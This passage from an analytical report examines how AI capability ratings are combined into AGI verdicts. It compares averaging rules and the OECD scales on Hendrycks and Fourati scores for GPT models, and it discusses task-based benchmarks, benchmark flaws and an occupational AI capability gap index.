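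On this evidence, "lacks" is too strong, at least for written questions. The evidence for a higher rating is much weaker, because there were few questions, and each described the situation in words and had a correct answer. At a family dinner, a guest has to notice that an aunt has gone quiet, connect her silence with a remark made ten minutes earlier, work out without being told that she feels insulted, and decide whether to say anything. A model could answer every question about the marble correctly and still fail to do any of this.

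## How separate ratings are combined into one verdict

Once assessors have rated every ability, someone has to combine the ratings into a yes-or-no verdict or a single figure for progress. If a system were equally good at everything, any sensible rule for combining them would give the same answer. AI systems are much better at some things than others, so the choice of rule can greatly change the result. GPT-5's ten scores combine to 57% under one rule, about 24% under another and zero under a third.

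### The main rules

Suppose a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another. Under an all-scales rule, it passes only if its lowest score reaches the required mark *T*:

min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *T*

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on *n* abilities. The minimum is 10%, and improving the stronger ability cannot raise it.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

A = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

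An equally weighted average gives the system 50%. Ten points gained on one ability make up for ten points lost on another, however low the weaker score already is.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root:

G = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For a system that scores 90% and 10%, the geometric mean is 30%, the square root of the two scores' product. Strengths can still offset weaknesses, but only in proportion. If the weaker score halved to 5%, the stronger one would have to double to an impossible 180% to keep the mean at 30%. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

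These rules all belong to one family, the generalised means:

M*ₚ* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is 18% in the example, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. A system with 50% on both abilities would get 50% at every value of *p*.

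The OECD's benchmark uses the all-scales rule, which suits its ordinal levels because, unlike an average, it doesn't depend on the distances between them.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. Each of their ten domains is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
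| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding hidden rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds and most images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucination; some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Reasoning about images; scanning them |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music |
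| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of those points, and sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, account for another 10. GPT-5 scored 58% in an earlier version of the paper.

These scores are old by the field's standards. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave the same two totals as its main results. Newer models would probably score higher, at least on vision. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes leading models as still struggling with visual reasoning but improving quickly.

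Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts hold it back however good the others are. That comparison fits taking the lowest domain score much better than averaging the scores. They also recognise that their scoring would give 90% to a system with full marks in nine domains and none for memory storage, even though its "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do.

Averaging doesn't make their definition of AGI too lenient, because they require a total of 100%. No domain can contribute more than 10 points, so a system can reach 100% only with full marks in all ten. At that threshold, the average and the all-scales rule give the same verdict. Averaging matters for totals below 100%, which are the ones people quote, and it would matter for the verdict if someone lowered the threshold to 90%.

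### What a missing memory does to the total

GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage. Under the arithmetic mean, it loses 10 points for this, the same as it would for a zero in any other domain. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left the domain out, GPT-5's average over the other nine would have been 63%. Under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean or the minimum, the single zero makes the overall score zero.

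GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so the strict rules can't distinguish them. This is a serious fault in a measure of progress, because reading and mathematics rose to full marks between the two models and reasoning rose from zero to 70%, while the minimum score stayed at zero.

A score of zero may also not mean that a system lacks an ability entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues write that both models lack "appreciable" memory storage, so the models may still have a little. They award marks in whole points, so a system with a trace of an ability can get the same zero as one with none. Rounding a trace down to zero hardly changes the average, but it makes the geometric mean zero.

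### Fourati's coherence-based measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a compromise between the average and stricter ways of combining scores. Fourati argues that general intelligence should mean adequate ability in every essential domain, and that an average lets strong domains hide a complete failure in one of them. But Fourati also considers the minimum too crude, because it reflects only the weakest domain's score, and the harmonic mean too harsh on uneven systems.

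The proposal is to calculate the generalised mean at every *p* from −1 to 1 and take the average of the results:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M*ₚ* d*p*

The integral is called the AUC, or "area under the curve", because it measures the area under a graph of M*ₚ* against *p*. The curve is high and flat for an even profile, but for a jagged one it drops steeply as *p* falls, because the strengths count for less.

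Fourati applied this to the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, using the version with a total of 58% for GPT-5:

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The measure reflects GPT-5's progress, which the minimum does not, and it penalizes the model's lack of memory far more than the average does. But the 24% figure depends heavily on two technical choices.

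The score depends partly on the range of *p* over which Fourati averages. GPT-5's curve is almost flat at zero for most of the negative half, so including that half adds little area but doubles the width. GPT-5 would get about 45% with a range from 0 to 1, and about 16% with a range from −2 to 1. Fourati stops at −1 because the range should penalise imbalance without collapsing the score to zero, which is sensible but doesn't single out one range.

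The other choice is how to treat zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, but Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny floor, so GPT-5 gets 16% in the table. That figure is consistent with a floor of one millionth of full marks, a level of ability that no memory test could distinguish from none. If the floor is instead a millionth of a percentage point, as the main formula implies, the geometric mean is about 10%. With a floor of 1%, it would be 39%.

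The AUC is less sensitive than the geometric mean to floors that small, and GPT-5's AUC would be about 22% with a true zero. However, the AUC is extremely sensitive to small real scores. The next table starts from the 57% profile and changes only the memory storage score.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 10% | 48% |
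| 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% | 54% |
| 100% | 67% | 61% | 30% | 61% |

An increase from 0% to 10% for memory storage is one mark, the smallest that Hendrycks and colleagues award. A model could earn it by remembering yesterday's grocery list, even if it forgot everything else. That one mark would double the AUC, while the remaining nine together would add only 13 points. Fourati presents a similar jump, for an imaginary successor with 30% for memory storage, as a sign that small improvements in the weakest abilities can matter a great deal. They can, but remembering a grocery list is too small an improvement to justify doubling a measure of general intelligence.

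Fourati also argues that the AUC agrees better than the average with hard tests of reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, which is closer to the AUC of 24% than to the average of 58%. This is weak support, because test scores depend on how hard the questions are, and two figures can be close by accident. Fourati reports in an appendix that GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, scored 17.6% on those puzzles but 88.1% on a test of scientific knowledge, which is well above even the 58% average.

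### Newer models on other tests

The same appendix applies the method to 17 existing benchmarks, including tests of coding, mathematics and video. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, gets an AUC of 67%. This does not show that AI rose from 24% to 67% of the way to general intelligence within months, because none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a system can store new memories over days, which is the worst weakness in GPT-5's profile. Fourati warns that no such percentage can measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

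The benchmark scores show that the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 58% to 56%. Claude has the higher geometric mean, at 42% to 40%, mainly because GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of reading computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2%. Claude also has the higher harmonic mean, at 17% to 11%. The harmonic mean is calculated from the reciprocals of the scores, and about two thirds of the difference between the models' summed reciprocals comes from a mathematics contest on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. That gap is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

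### When strengths make up for weaknesses

Whether an average or a stricter rule is right depends partly on whether an AI system's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses. AI systems do use some strengths this way, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". For example, they reread old notes instead of remembering, and look facts up with a search tool to avoid hallucination.

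Strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another, but only for particular pairs of abilities and particular tasks. Rereading notes can substitute for memory on a short task, but skill at algebra can't. Generalised means with equal weights don't capture this because they treat every pair of abilities alike. The arithmetic mean lets a high algebra score offset a very low memory score, while the minimum gives no credit for rereading notes, even when that is good enough for most of a user's tasks.

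The means also treat a weakness the same way whichever ability it affects. If a professor deaf from birth and a colleague who can form no new memories each had full marks in everything else, both would get 90% under the arithmetic mean and zero under the geometric mean. Yet the professor can do most academic work and nobody would doubt her general intelligence, while her colleague couldn't supervise a student from one week to the next. Fourati points to research in which extreme imbalance goes with impairment. The colleague fits that pattern, but the professor doesn't, at least not in the sense relevant to general intelligence.

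Fourati also cites evidence from psychology that people who do well in one domain tend to do well in the rest. This helps explain why a single total works fairly well for people, because each person's scores are usually close enough together for an average to describe them. It doesn't show that a weak domain limits the others in a machine, whose abilities may have developed separately. Stronger evidence would be to improve one ability in an AI system and measure how much better it becomes at tasks that need several.

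### Equal weights and weights by importance

An assessor could deal with the two professors by giving memory more weight than hearing. The weighted mean is

W = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

where the weights add up to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues set every weight to 0.1 in order to reward breadth, and accept that other weights "could be reasonable".

GPT-5's total would change considerably under different weights. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics shared half the weight, and the other seven domains shared the rest, GPT-5 would get 68%. If the three memory domains shared half the weight instead, it would get 48%. But GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

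With equal weights, a company can't adjust the weighting to favor its own model. But the designers still influence the result by choosing how finely to divide each ability. Memory fills three of the ten domains, so it gets 30% of the weight. If Hendrycks and colleagues had merged the three into one domain and averaged their scores, GPT-5's total would have been 65%. Its lowest score would have risen from zero to 27%, so the stricter rules also depend on these divisions.

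The weights within the domains aren't equal. Planning is worth one point in the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Speech recognition is worth four of the ten points for hearing. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's score for hearing would fall from 60% to 33% if the five parts of hearing counted equally, and to almost nothing under a geometric mean. Fourati concludes that 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, but this holds only if the strict rule applies within each domain as well as between domains. An educated adult with no sense of rhythm would also score almost nothing for hearing under that rule.

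Weighting abilities by importance requires specifying what they are important for. In the OECD's AI Capability Gap index, the occupation determines which abilities matter. Dexterity, for example, matters more for a roofer than for a translator. General intelligence isn't tied to an occupation, so its weights need another basis. Fourati suggests deriving them from how much other tasks depend on each ability, but nobody has yet done so for these ten domains.

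No set of positive weights solves the original problem either. Even if memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the remainder, GPT-5 would still get 32% with no memory at all. Weights change how much a complete failure lowers the total, but strengths elsewhere can always make up some of the loss. An assessor who thinks an ability is indispensable should set a minimum score for it, and can then average the rest. With a minimum for memory, a system that has none would fail, but the deaf professor could still pass.

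### One system or the best of many

All these calculations assume that the scores come from one system. To ensure this, Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode throughout. If they had chosen the best mode for each test, they might have credited GPT-5 with both the careful reasoning of its slow mode and the quick reactions of its fast one, which no user could have at once.

The OECD's published profile is different, since each rating belongs to the best system of any kind on that scale. If *s*ⱼᵢ is the level of system *j* on scale *i*, the lowest rating in the OECD's profile is

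minᵢ maxⱼ *s*ⱼᵢ

An assessor who wants a single machine at human level needs the other order, which takes each system's lowest rating and then finds the best system:

maxⱼ minᵢ *s*ⱼᵢ

The OECD's method takes the best rating any machine achieves on each scale. The lowest rating in the resulting profile can never be below any single machine's lowest rating, and it may be much higher. If nine machines were each at level 5 on a different scale and level 1 on the other eight, the profile would show nine 5s, a perfect result. Every machine would still have a lowest rating of 1, and none of the others could replace the one rated 5 for conversation.

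The difference was already visible in the ratings for November 2024. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* attributes the rating of 2 for problem solving to older symbolic programs and the 3 for creativity to AlphaZero. Language models alone would have scored one level lower on each of these scales and matched the published profile on the other four for which the OECD rated them. A language model on its own also cannot pick up objects. The published profile therefore did not describe any existing system, including the chatbots that most readers would have had in mind.

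The OECD did not combine the strengths of different systems within a scale. The experts left both GPT-4o and the robot AIBO at level 2 for social interaction instead of adding their different strengths together to reach level 3. If the question is whether AI has general intelligence, it is hard to see why different systems should be combined across the nine scales but not within one. Combining them across scales makes better sense for studying jobs, because an employer can buy one machine for the paperwork and another for the warehouse.

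The language models' ratings also look more certain than they are when given as single numbers. For problem solving, their overall level of 1 comes only from the OECD's *From PISA to AI*. The overview gives them no level, and the OECD's chapter with the full scales gives them a 3 for coping with everyday language and roughly a 1 for the kinds of problems. The texts don't specify how to combine these two ratings. Taking the minimum gives 1 and averaging gives 2, so the choice of rule affects the result even within a single scale, before the nine scales are combined.

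Metacognition has a similar problem. The chapter with the full scales puts models such as GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", so the top of that range is above the published state of the art.

The OECD could avoid much of this by publishing a row of ratings for each leading system, above a row showing the best rating that any system achieves on each scale. Its experts would have more work, because they would have to rate a chatbot on every scale, not only the ones where it leads. But a minister could then see whether any single system came close to level 5 on all of them.

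### Reporting the profile without a total

Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to report a system's profile as well as its total. The profile keeps information that every rule for combining the ratings discards. A hospital could see from a profile, but not from a single score of 57% or 24%, that a system can explain a treatment but won't remember the patient the next day.

Profiles also let readers rank some systems without a rule for combining ratings. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so its profile is better however the domains are weighted. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each score higher on some of Fourati's 17 benchmarks, so ranking them requires deciding which benchmarks matter more. A total would hide that decision inside a formula. Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the average alongside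 the AUC.

The drawback of publishing separate scores without a total is that people want a single number. If evaluators publish ten scores, a journalist can easily add them up, and will probably weight them equally without saying so. A government that has written "human-level AI" into a law or contract needs a yes or no, and separate scores don't provide one unless the government has already chosen a rule for combining them.

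The best rule for testing human-level general intelligence is the all-scales rule, which requires a single system to reach a set level on every scale. It needs neither weights nor known distances between levels, and when the set level is the top one, it gives the same verdict as requiring an average of 100%. However, it requires very reliable ratings. Suppose a machine has reached level 5 on all nine of the OECD's scales, and the experts have a 90% chance of recognising this on each scale, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all nine 5s is 0.9^9, or about 39%, so the experts would wrongly fail it about 61% of the time.

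## How scales compare with task-based tests

An assessor who distrusts ratings can instead test AI systems on actual work. The OECD rejected this approach because an economy contains thousands of tasks and each one mixes several abilities. It accepts that economists learned a great deal by studying tasks instead of whole occupations, since a new machine may take over only part of a job. But a minister who read a list of ten thousand tasks that AI can or can't do still wouldn't know what kind of progress AI had made.

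Tasks often require a mixture of abilities, which matters most when a system fails. Suppose a hospital's AI phone service fails to rebook a patient's appointment. It may have misheard the date, forgotten that she can't travel on Fridays, or missed the signs that she was upset and about to hang up. The hospital knows only that the task failed, so it can't easily predict which other tasks will go wrong. Accurate ratings of the system's hearing, memory and social skill would help the hospital predict them.

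The case for tasks is also strong. The hospital wants rebooked appointments, and it can see whether a patient has one, whereas it can only infer how good the system's memory is. It can repeat the test with 500 other calls, and another hospital can check the result.

The number of tasks is less of an obstacle than the OECD suggests, because an assessor can test a sample. If a system completes half of 400 tasks drawn at random from a long list, its success rate on the whole list is probably within about five percentage points of 50%. Mixing abilities in one task can even be an advantage, because a system might do well on separate tests of hearing, memory and tact but still fail to use all three in one phone call.

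A task-based test needs a list of tasks to sample from. Lists of work tasks exist, but nobody has a list of everything a generally intelligent machine should be able to do. Task-based tests are therefore better for judging whether AI can do a known job than for judging whether it has general intelligence.

### Tests based on games, software and paid work

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses small turn-based games instead of existing work. The games come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who played the same ones. This fits Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning.

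When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, but the higher score may be more relevant to a buyer who gets the model and the software together.

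A perfect score would show that a system can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, which is evidence about its learning and planning. But the system might forget the games by the following week, and the test would not measure whether it could comfort a friend or carry a tray. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, measures how long a task can be before a system becomes unreliable. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. As in ADeLe, a falling curve describes the model's chance of success, but METR plots it against human working time instead of demand level. The model's time horizon is the working time at which the curve passes through 50%.

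In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In spring 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A test needs enough hard tasks to show where a system starts to fail.

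Time horizons partly fill a gap in the capability scales, none of which measures how long a system can work without help. They have no maximum score, since a horizon can always be longer. But a system with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length. If a two-week project consisted of five such tasks, and success on one didn't affect the others, the system would complete all five only about 3% of the time. Its horizon could also be much shorter for work outside software, such as settling a dispute between two colleagues.

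OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on tasks drawn from paid professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues, who published it in 2025, chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with a finished piece of work for each. Other professionals compare the AI's work with the human version without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

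A system that won or tied every comparison would match experienced people in far more professions than any one person could practise. However, the system receives its instructions and files at the start and submits a single version, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the client wants and then adapt when the client changes his mind.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the original. The best system at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Newer systems have probably improved on that. A perfect score would show that AI could replace people in many kinds of freelance work, but not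 that it could manage a team or do physical work.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both appeared in autumn 2025 and both use paid work, but the best result was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were much longer on average and often involved awkward material, such as 3D models. Either figure alone would have given a very misleading idea of how well AI could do paid work.

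### What goes wrong with benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks both show how quickly a benchmark can approach saturation, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Researchers then need a harder test, and they can't compare its scores directly with the old ones.

Many benchmarks also contain mistakes. MMLU, for years a standard test of knowledge, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each subject and estimated that about 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of a test's questions, a system that knows all the right answers will score 95%, and one that scores 99% has probably memorised some of the mistakes.

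Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of the school mathematics test GSM8K to measure how much models gain from having seen public questions in training. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Exposure to a test therefore doesn't always inflate scores, but measuring any inflation requires writing new questions.

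A test with correct, unseen questions may still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 systematic review, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks aimed to measure qualities, such as reasoning, whose definitions are vague or disputed. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, using whatever questions were easy to get. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so one model's small lead over another on the rest could easily be due to luck.

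One of the review's examples is a mathematics contest that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do very well on the contest but make mistakes once the numbers got larger, which would surprise a reader who took the score as a measure of mathematical ability.

### What the scales inherit

When the OECD's experts rely on benchmark results, their ratings can have the same weaknesses. Saturation does the least harm. If every leading system scores 98% on a test of level 3 skills, the test can still support a rating of 3, though it can't show whether any system deserves a 4. Mistakes in the questions matter more, because the OECD requires reliable performance. An expert might rate a system too low for failing 6% of a test when the mistakes were in those questions.

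Training on test material is more serious, since it can make a system seem to belong at a higher level. The published rating hides this problem, because readers who see "level 3" may not know which tests the experts used. With a GSM8K score, they can at least find out that the questions are public.

The scales also make construct validity harder to establish, because an expert has to judge first whether a test measures an ability such as reasoning, and then whether that reasoning matches the description of a level. ADeLe makes the first judgement easier by rating what each question demands, but errors and leaked questions affect its results too.

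Expert ratings are somewhat less vulnerable than raw scores to problems with individual tests. The panel can discount a suspicious result or look for newer evidence, and the level descriptions remain usable after a test becomes too easy. On scales with few good benchmarks, the experts rely on their own opinions instead of flawed tests, but those opinions are harder for outsiders to inspect.

### From scales back to jobs

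The OECD's measure of occupational exposure links the scales back to work by comparing AI's level on each of the nine scales with the level an occupation requires. *Competencias básicas de los adultos e inteligencia artificial* (Sanz, 2026), a report for the Spanish research foundation Funcas, describes the method and the results of the July 2026 revision.

Analysts from five OECD departments rated the requirements of 40 occupations. Large language models then rated the rest of the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET, a US database, and the OECD checked the models' reliability against the human ratings. Each occupation has a requirement on each of nine scales, so people rated about 360 of the roughly 8,100 requirements. The OECD had originally planned to ask experts on the jobs themselves, according to its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*. A payroll clerk, for example, might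 know about difficulties in the job that an OECD analyst would miss.

The AI Capability Gap index is a weighted sum of the shortfalls:

G = *w*₁ max(0, *r*₁ − *a*₁) + … + *w*₉ max(0, *r*₉ − *a*₉)

Here *r* is the level the occupation requires on a scale, *a* is AI's level on that scale and *w* is the importance of that capability in the occupation. Sanz gives the calculation in words. The floor of zero is an inference from the results, because six occupations have an index of exactly 0.00, which would be unlikely if a surplus on one scale could cancel a shortfall on another.

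An index of zero is similar to a pass on every scale, because AI has to meet every requirement that carries weight. Above zero, the index adds up levels from different scales as if the levels were all the same size, which ordinal scales don't justify.

A zero also doesn't mean that any one product can meet all the requirements. If the index uses AlphaZero's rating of 3 for creativity, a job that requires level 3 has no creativity gap, even though the chatbot an employer would buy is below that level.

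### The results by occupation

Office and administrative support has by far the smallest gap, at 0.8, followed by production at 1.8 and food preparation and serving at 2.4. Education has a gap of 5.8. The next table shows other groups, with the OECD's estimate of what would happen if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level.

| Occupational group | Current gap | Gap after a one-level cognitive advance |
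|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sales | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Protective services | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Management | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Healthcare | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Community and social services | 6.4 | 2.7 |

The July revision made little difference. In May, InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gave 2.0 for production, and Il Foglio's *In Italia c’è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell’AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026) gave 5.7 for healthcare.

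The differences between individual occupations are larger. Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers are among the six occupations at 0.00, and payroll clerks are at 0.03. Chief executives are at the other end at 11.71, along with firefighters at 10.01 and lawyers at 9.53.

According to Sanz, the gap remaining in the cognitive scenario is almost entirely cognitive for lawyers and social workers, and almost entirely physical for construction and repair, where it would be 2.6. A government that expected reasoning to improve faster than robotics would therefore plan differently for lawyers and roofers, although their total gaps would be almost the same.

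The average gaps on the nine scales suggest that the OECD used its ratings from November 2024. The average gap is 1.1 levels for social interaction, problem solving and metacognition, 0.7 for manipulation and 0.6 for robotic intelligence, all scales on which AI had a rating of 2. It is smaller on the four scales where AI had a 3: knowledge (0.5), language (0.4), vision (0.2) and creativity (0.1). Old ratings would produce this pattern, though it doesn't prove that the OECD used them. If AI has since gained a level on most of the cognitive scales, the last column of the table is closer to the present than the middle column.

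The largest gaps depend partly on the ratings for problem solving and social interaction, and the ADeLe study gives reason to question those ratings. Raising either rating by one level would shrink the gap for every occupation that requires more than level 2 on that scale.

### A teacher's task

The OECD illustrated the method with the O*NET task of adapting lessons and materials to pupils' different needs and interests. It tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction (to build rapport and respond to emotions), and level 4 in problem solving (to work out what is stopping a child from understanding).

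The table compares these requirements with the ratings of November 2024, giving the three scales equal weights of 1.

| Scale | Required level | AI's level | Gap | Gap if AI gains one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **4** |

A chatbot can do part of the work of adapting materials to pupils' needs, even though a gap of 7 makes the task look far beyond AI. If a teacher describes her class, the chatbot can write an easier worksheet on fractions for a boy who reads slowly and a harder one for a girl who is bored. It relies on the teacher for the rest, such as noticing that the boy has stopped trying because his friends laughed at him.

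A test in the style of GDPval would probably describe the class in the instructions, and the AI might do very well. In a real classroom, the AI would have to find out about the laughter for itself. The results could differ widely, though both tests would fairly measure something a teacher does. The OECD's analysis has the advantage of showing that the classroom test is harder mainly because of its social demands, but it can't show how often an AI would fail that test.

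The same difficulty affects whole occupations. Teachers also take the register and order exercise books, which require much lower levels of capability. AI may therefore be able to do many of a teacher's tasks even if its capabilities fall far short of those required for teaching as a profession. The OECD suggests that when AI has only some of the required capabilities, people and AI may work together, with people supplying the others.

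### Why other measures rank jobs differently

Other measures of exposure rank some jobs almost the opposite way. CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá* describes another OECD report, in which managers and chief executives are among the most exposed to AI and food preparation is among the least. On the capability gap index, chief executives have the largest gap, and food preparation is one of the most exposed groups.

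The two measures define "exposed" differently. In the other report, a job is exposed if AI could affect many of its tasks. A chief executive spends much of the day reading, writing and analysing, all of which AI can help with. On the gap index, a job is exposed if AI comes close to meeting all of its requirements, and a chief executive's job has very high requirements. A kitchen assistant gets less help from a chatbot, but the job requires lower levels of most capabilities.

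Sanz finds a correlation of 0.87 between an occupational group's gap and the average cognitive level it requires. The formula makes a high correlation likely because AI's levels are the same for every occupation. Gaps therefore differ between occupations only because of what the jobs require and how the OECD weights those requirements, and more demanding jobs will tend to have larger gaps whatever AI can do.

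The choice of measure also affects policy. Another Spanish study, which used an older index by Felten and colleagues, found that managers and professionals were among the most exposed groups, along with office staff. A ministry could use that result to justify AI training for managers, or the OECD's index to justify retraining clerks. Office staff are highly exposed on both measures, so supporting clerks would be the safer choice if the ministry could afford only one programme.

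### Whether the gaps predict performance

Nobody yet knows how well the gaps predict what AI can do at work. The OECD compared language models' ratings of the occupations with those of its analysts. Agreement shows that the models applied the scales as the analysts did, but both could be wrong about which jobs AI can do.

Employment figures wouldn't show how capable AI is. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that most studies linking exposure to employment can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the economy. Demand for bookkeeping has fallen, which fits the simple expectation that capable AI reduces demand for workers. But the economist Jeffrey Roach, quoted by InvestmentNews, points out that US diagnostic imaging centres have been hiring even as AI takes on more of the analysis, because cheaper scans have attracted more patients.

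The International Labour Organization similarly says in a 2026 brief, *Workers’ exposure to AI*, that exposure measures describe what is technically possible but don't establish whether automation would be profitable. According to Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026), the brief recommends treating these measures as "early warning indicators" of where tasks are likely to change.

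A better test would compare the gaps with success on work tasks. GDPval could be a starting point, because its occupations also come from O*NET. They include lawyers, whose gap is large, and shipping and inventory clerks, whose gap is 0.06. If the index predicts performance, AI should do much better against the clerks than against the lawyers. But GDPval contains only self-contained tasks on a computer, so excellent legal briefs from an AI would not contradict the lawyers' large gap, because the AI might still be unable to question a witness.

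A fair test would therefore need to cover the whole job:

1. Rate one named system on all nine scales and publish its gap for each occupation before the test begins.
2. Choose occupations with small, medium and large gaps, and draw tasks at random from what workers in each occupation actually do, including physical work and dealing with people.
3. Give the same tasks to the system and to experienced workers, with the tools they would normally have.
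4. Have other workers judge the results, where possible without knowing who or what produced them.
5. Check whether the system falls further behind the workers as the gap increases.

Physical tasks would make the test expensive, and an untested system should not treat patients or question suspects. Simulations could replace some of the dangerous work but would make the test less realistic.

The index could rank the jobs correctly even if a gap near zero didn't mean that the AI could do the job. Suppose payroll has a tiny gap, but payroll clerks complete 97% of their tasks correctly and the AI only 80% of the same tasks. If the AI does even worse in every occupation with a larger gap, the ranking is right. But an employer who took payroll's tiny gap to mean that the AI could replace the clerks would see the error rate rise from 3% to 20%.

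The index should also have to outperform simpler predictors. An occupation's average years of training might predict AI's success just as well, since jobs that require more training often require higher levels on the scales. METR's work suggests another predictor, the time a skilled person needs for a task. If either predicted success as well as the nine scales did, the scales might still help explain failures, but they would add little to the forecast.

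A later round could test the scales more directly. If the system's successor gained a level in language and stayed the same on the other scales, assessors could use the formula to predict which occupations' gaps would shrink. They could then repeat the tasks and check whether performance had improved more in those occupations than in the rest.

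## Whether the top level on every scale would show general intelligence

Even if the OECD's experts correctly rated a robot at level 5 on all nine scales, we would still have to infer whether it has general intelligence, because none of the scales measures general intelligence itself.

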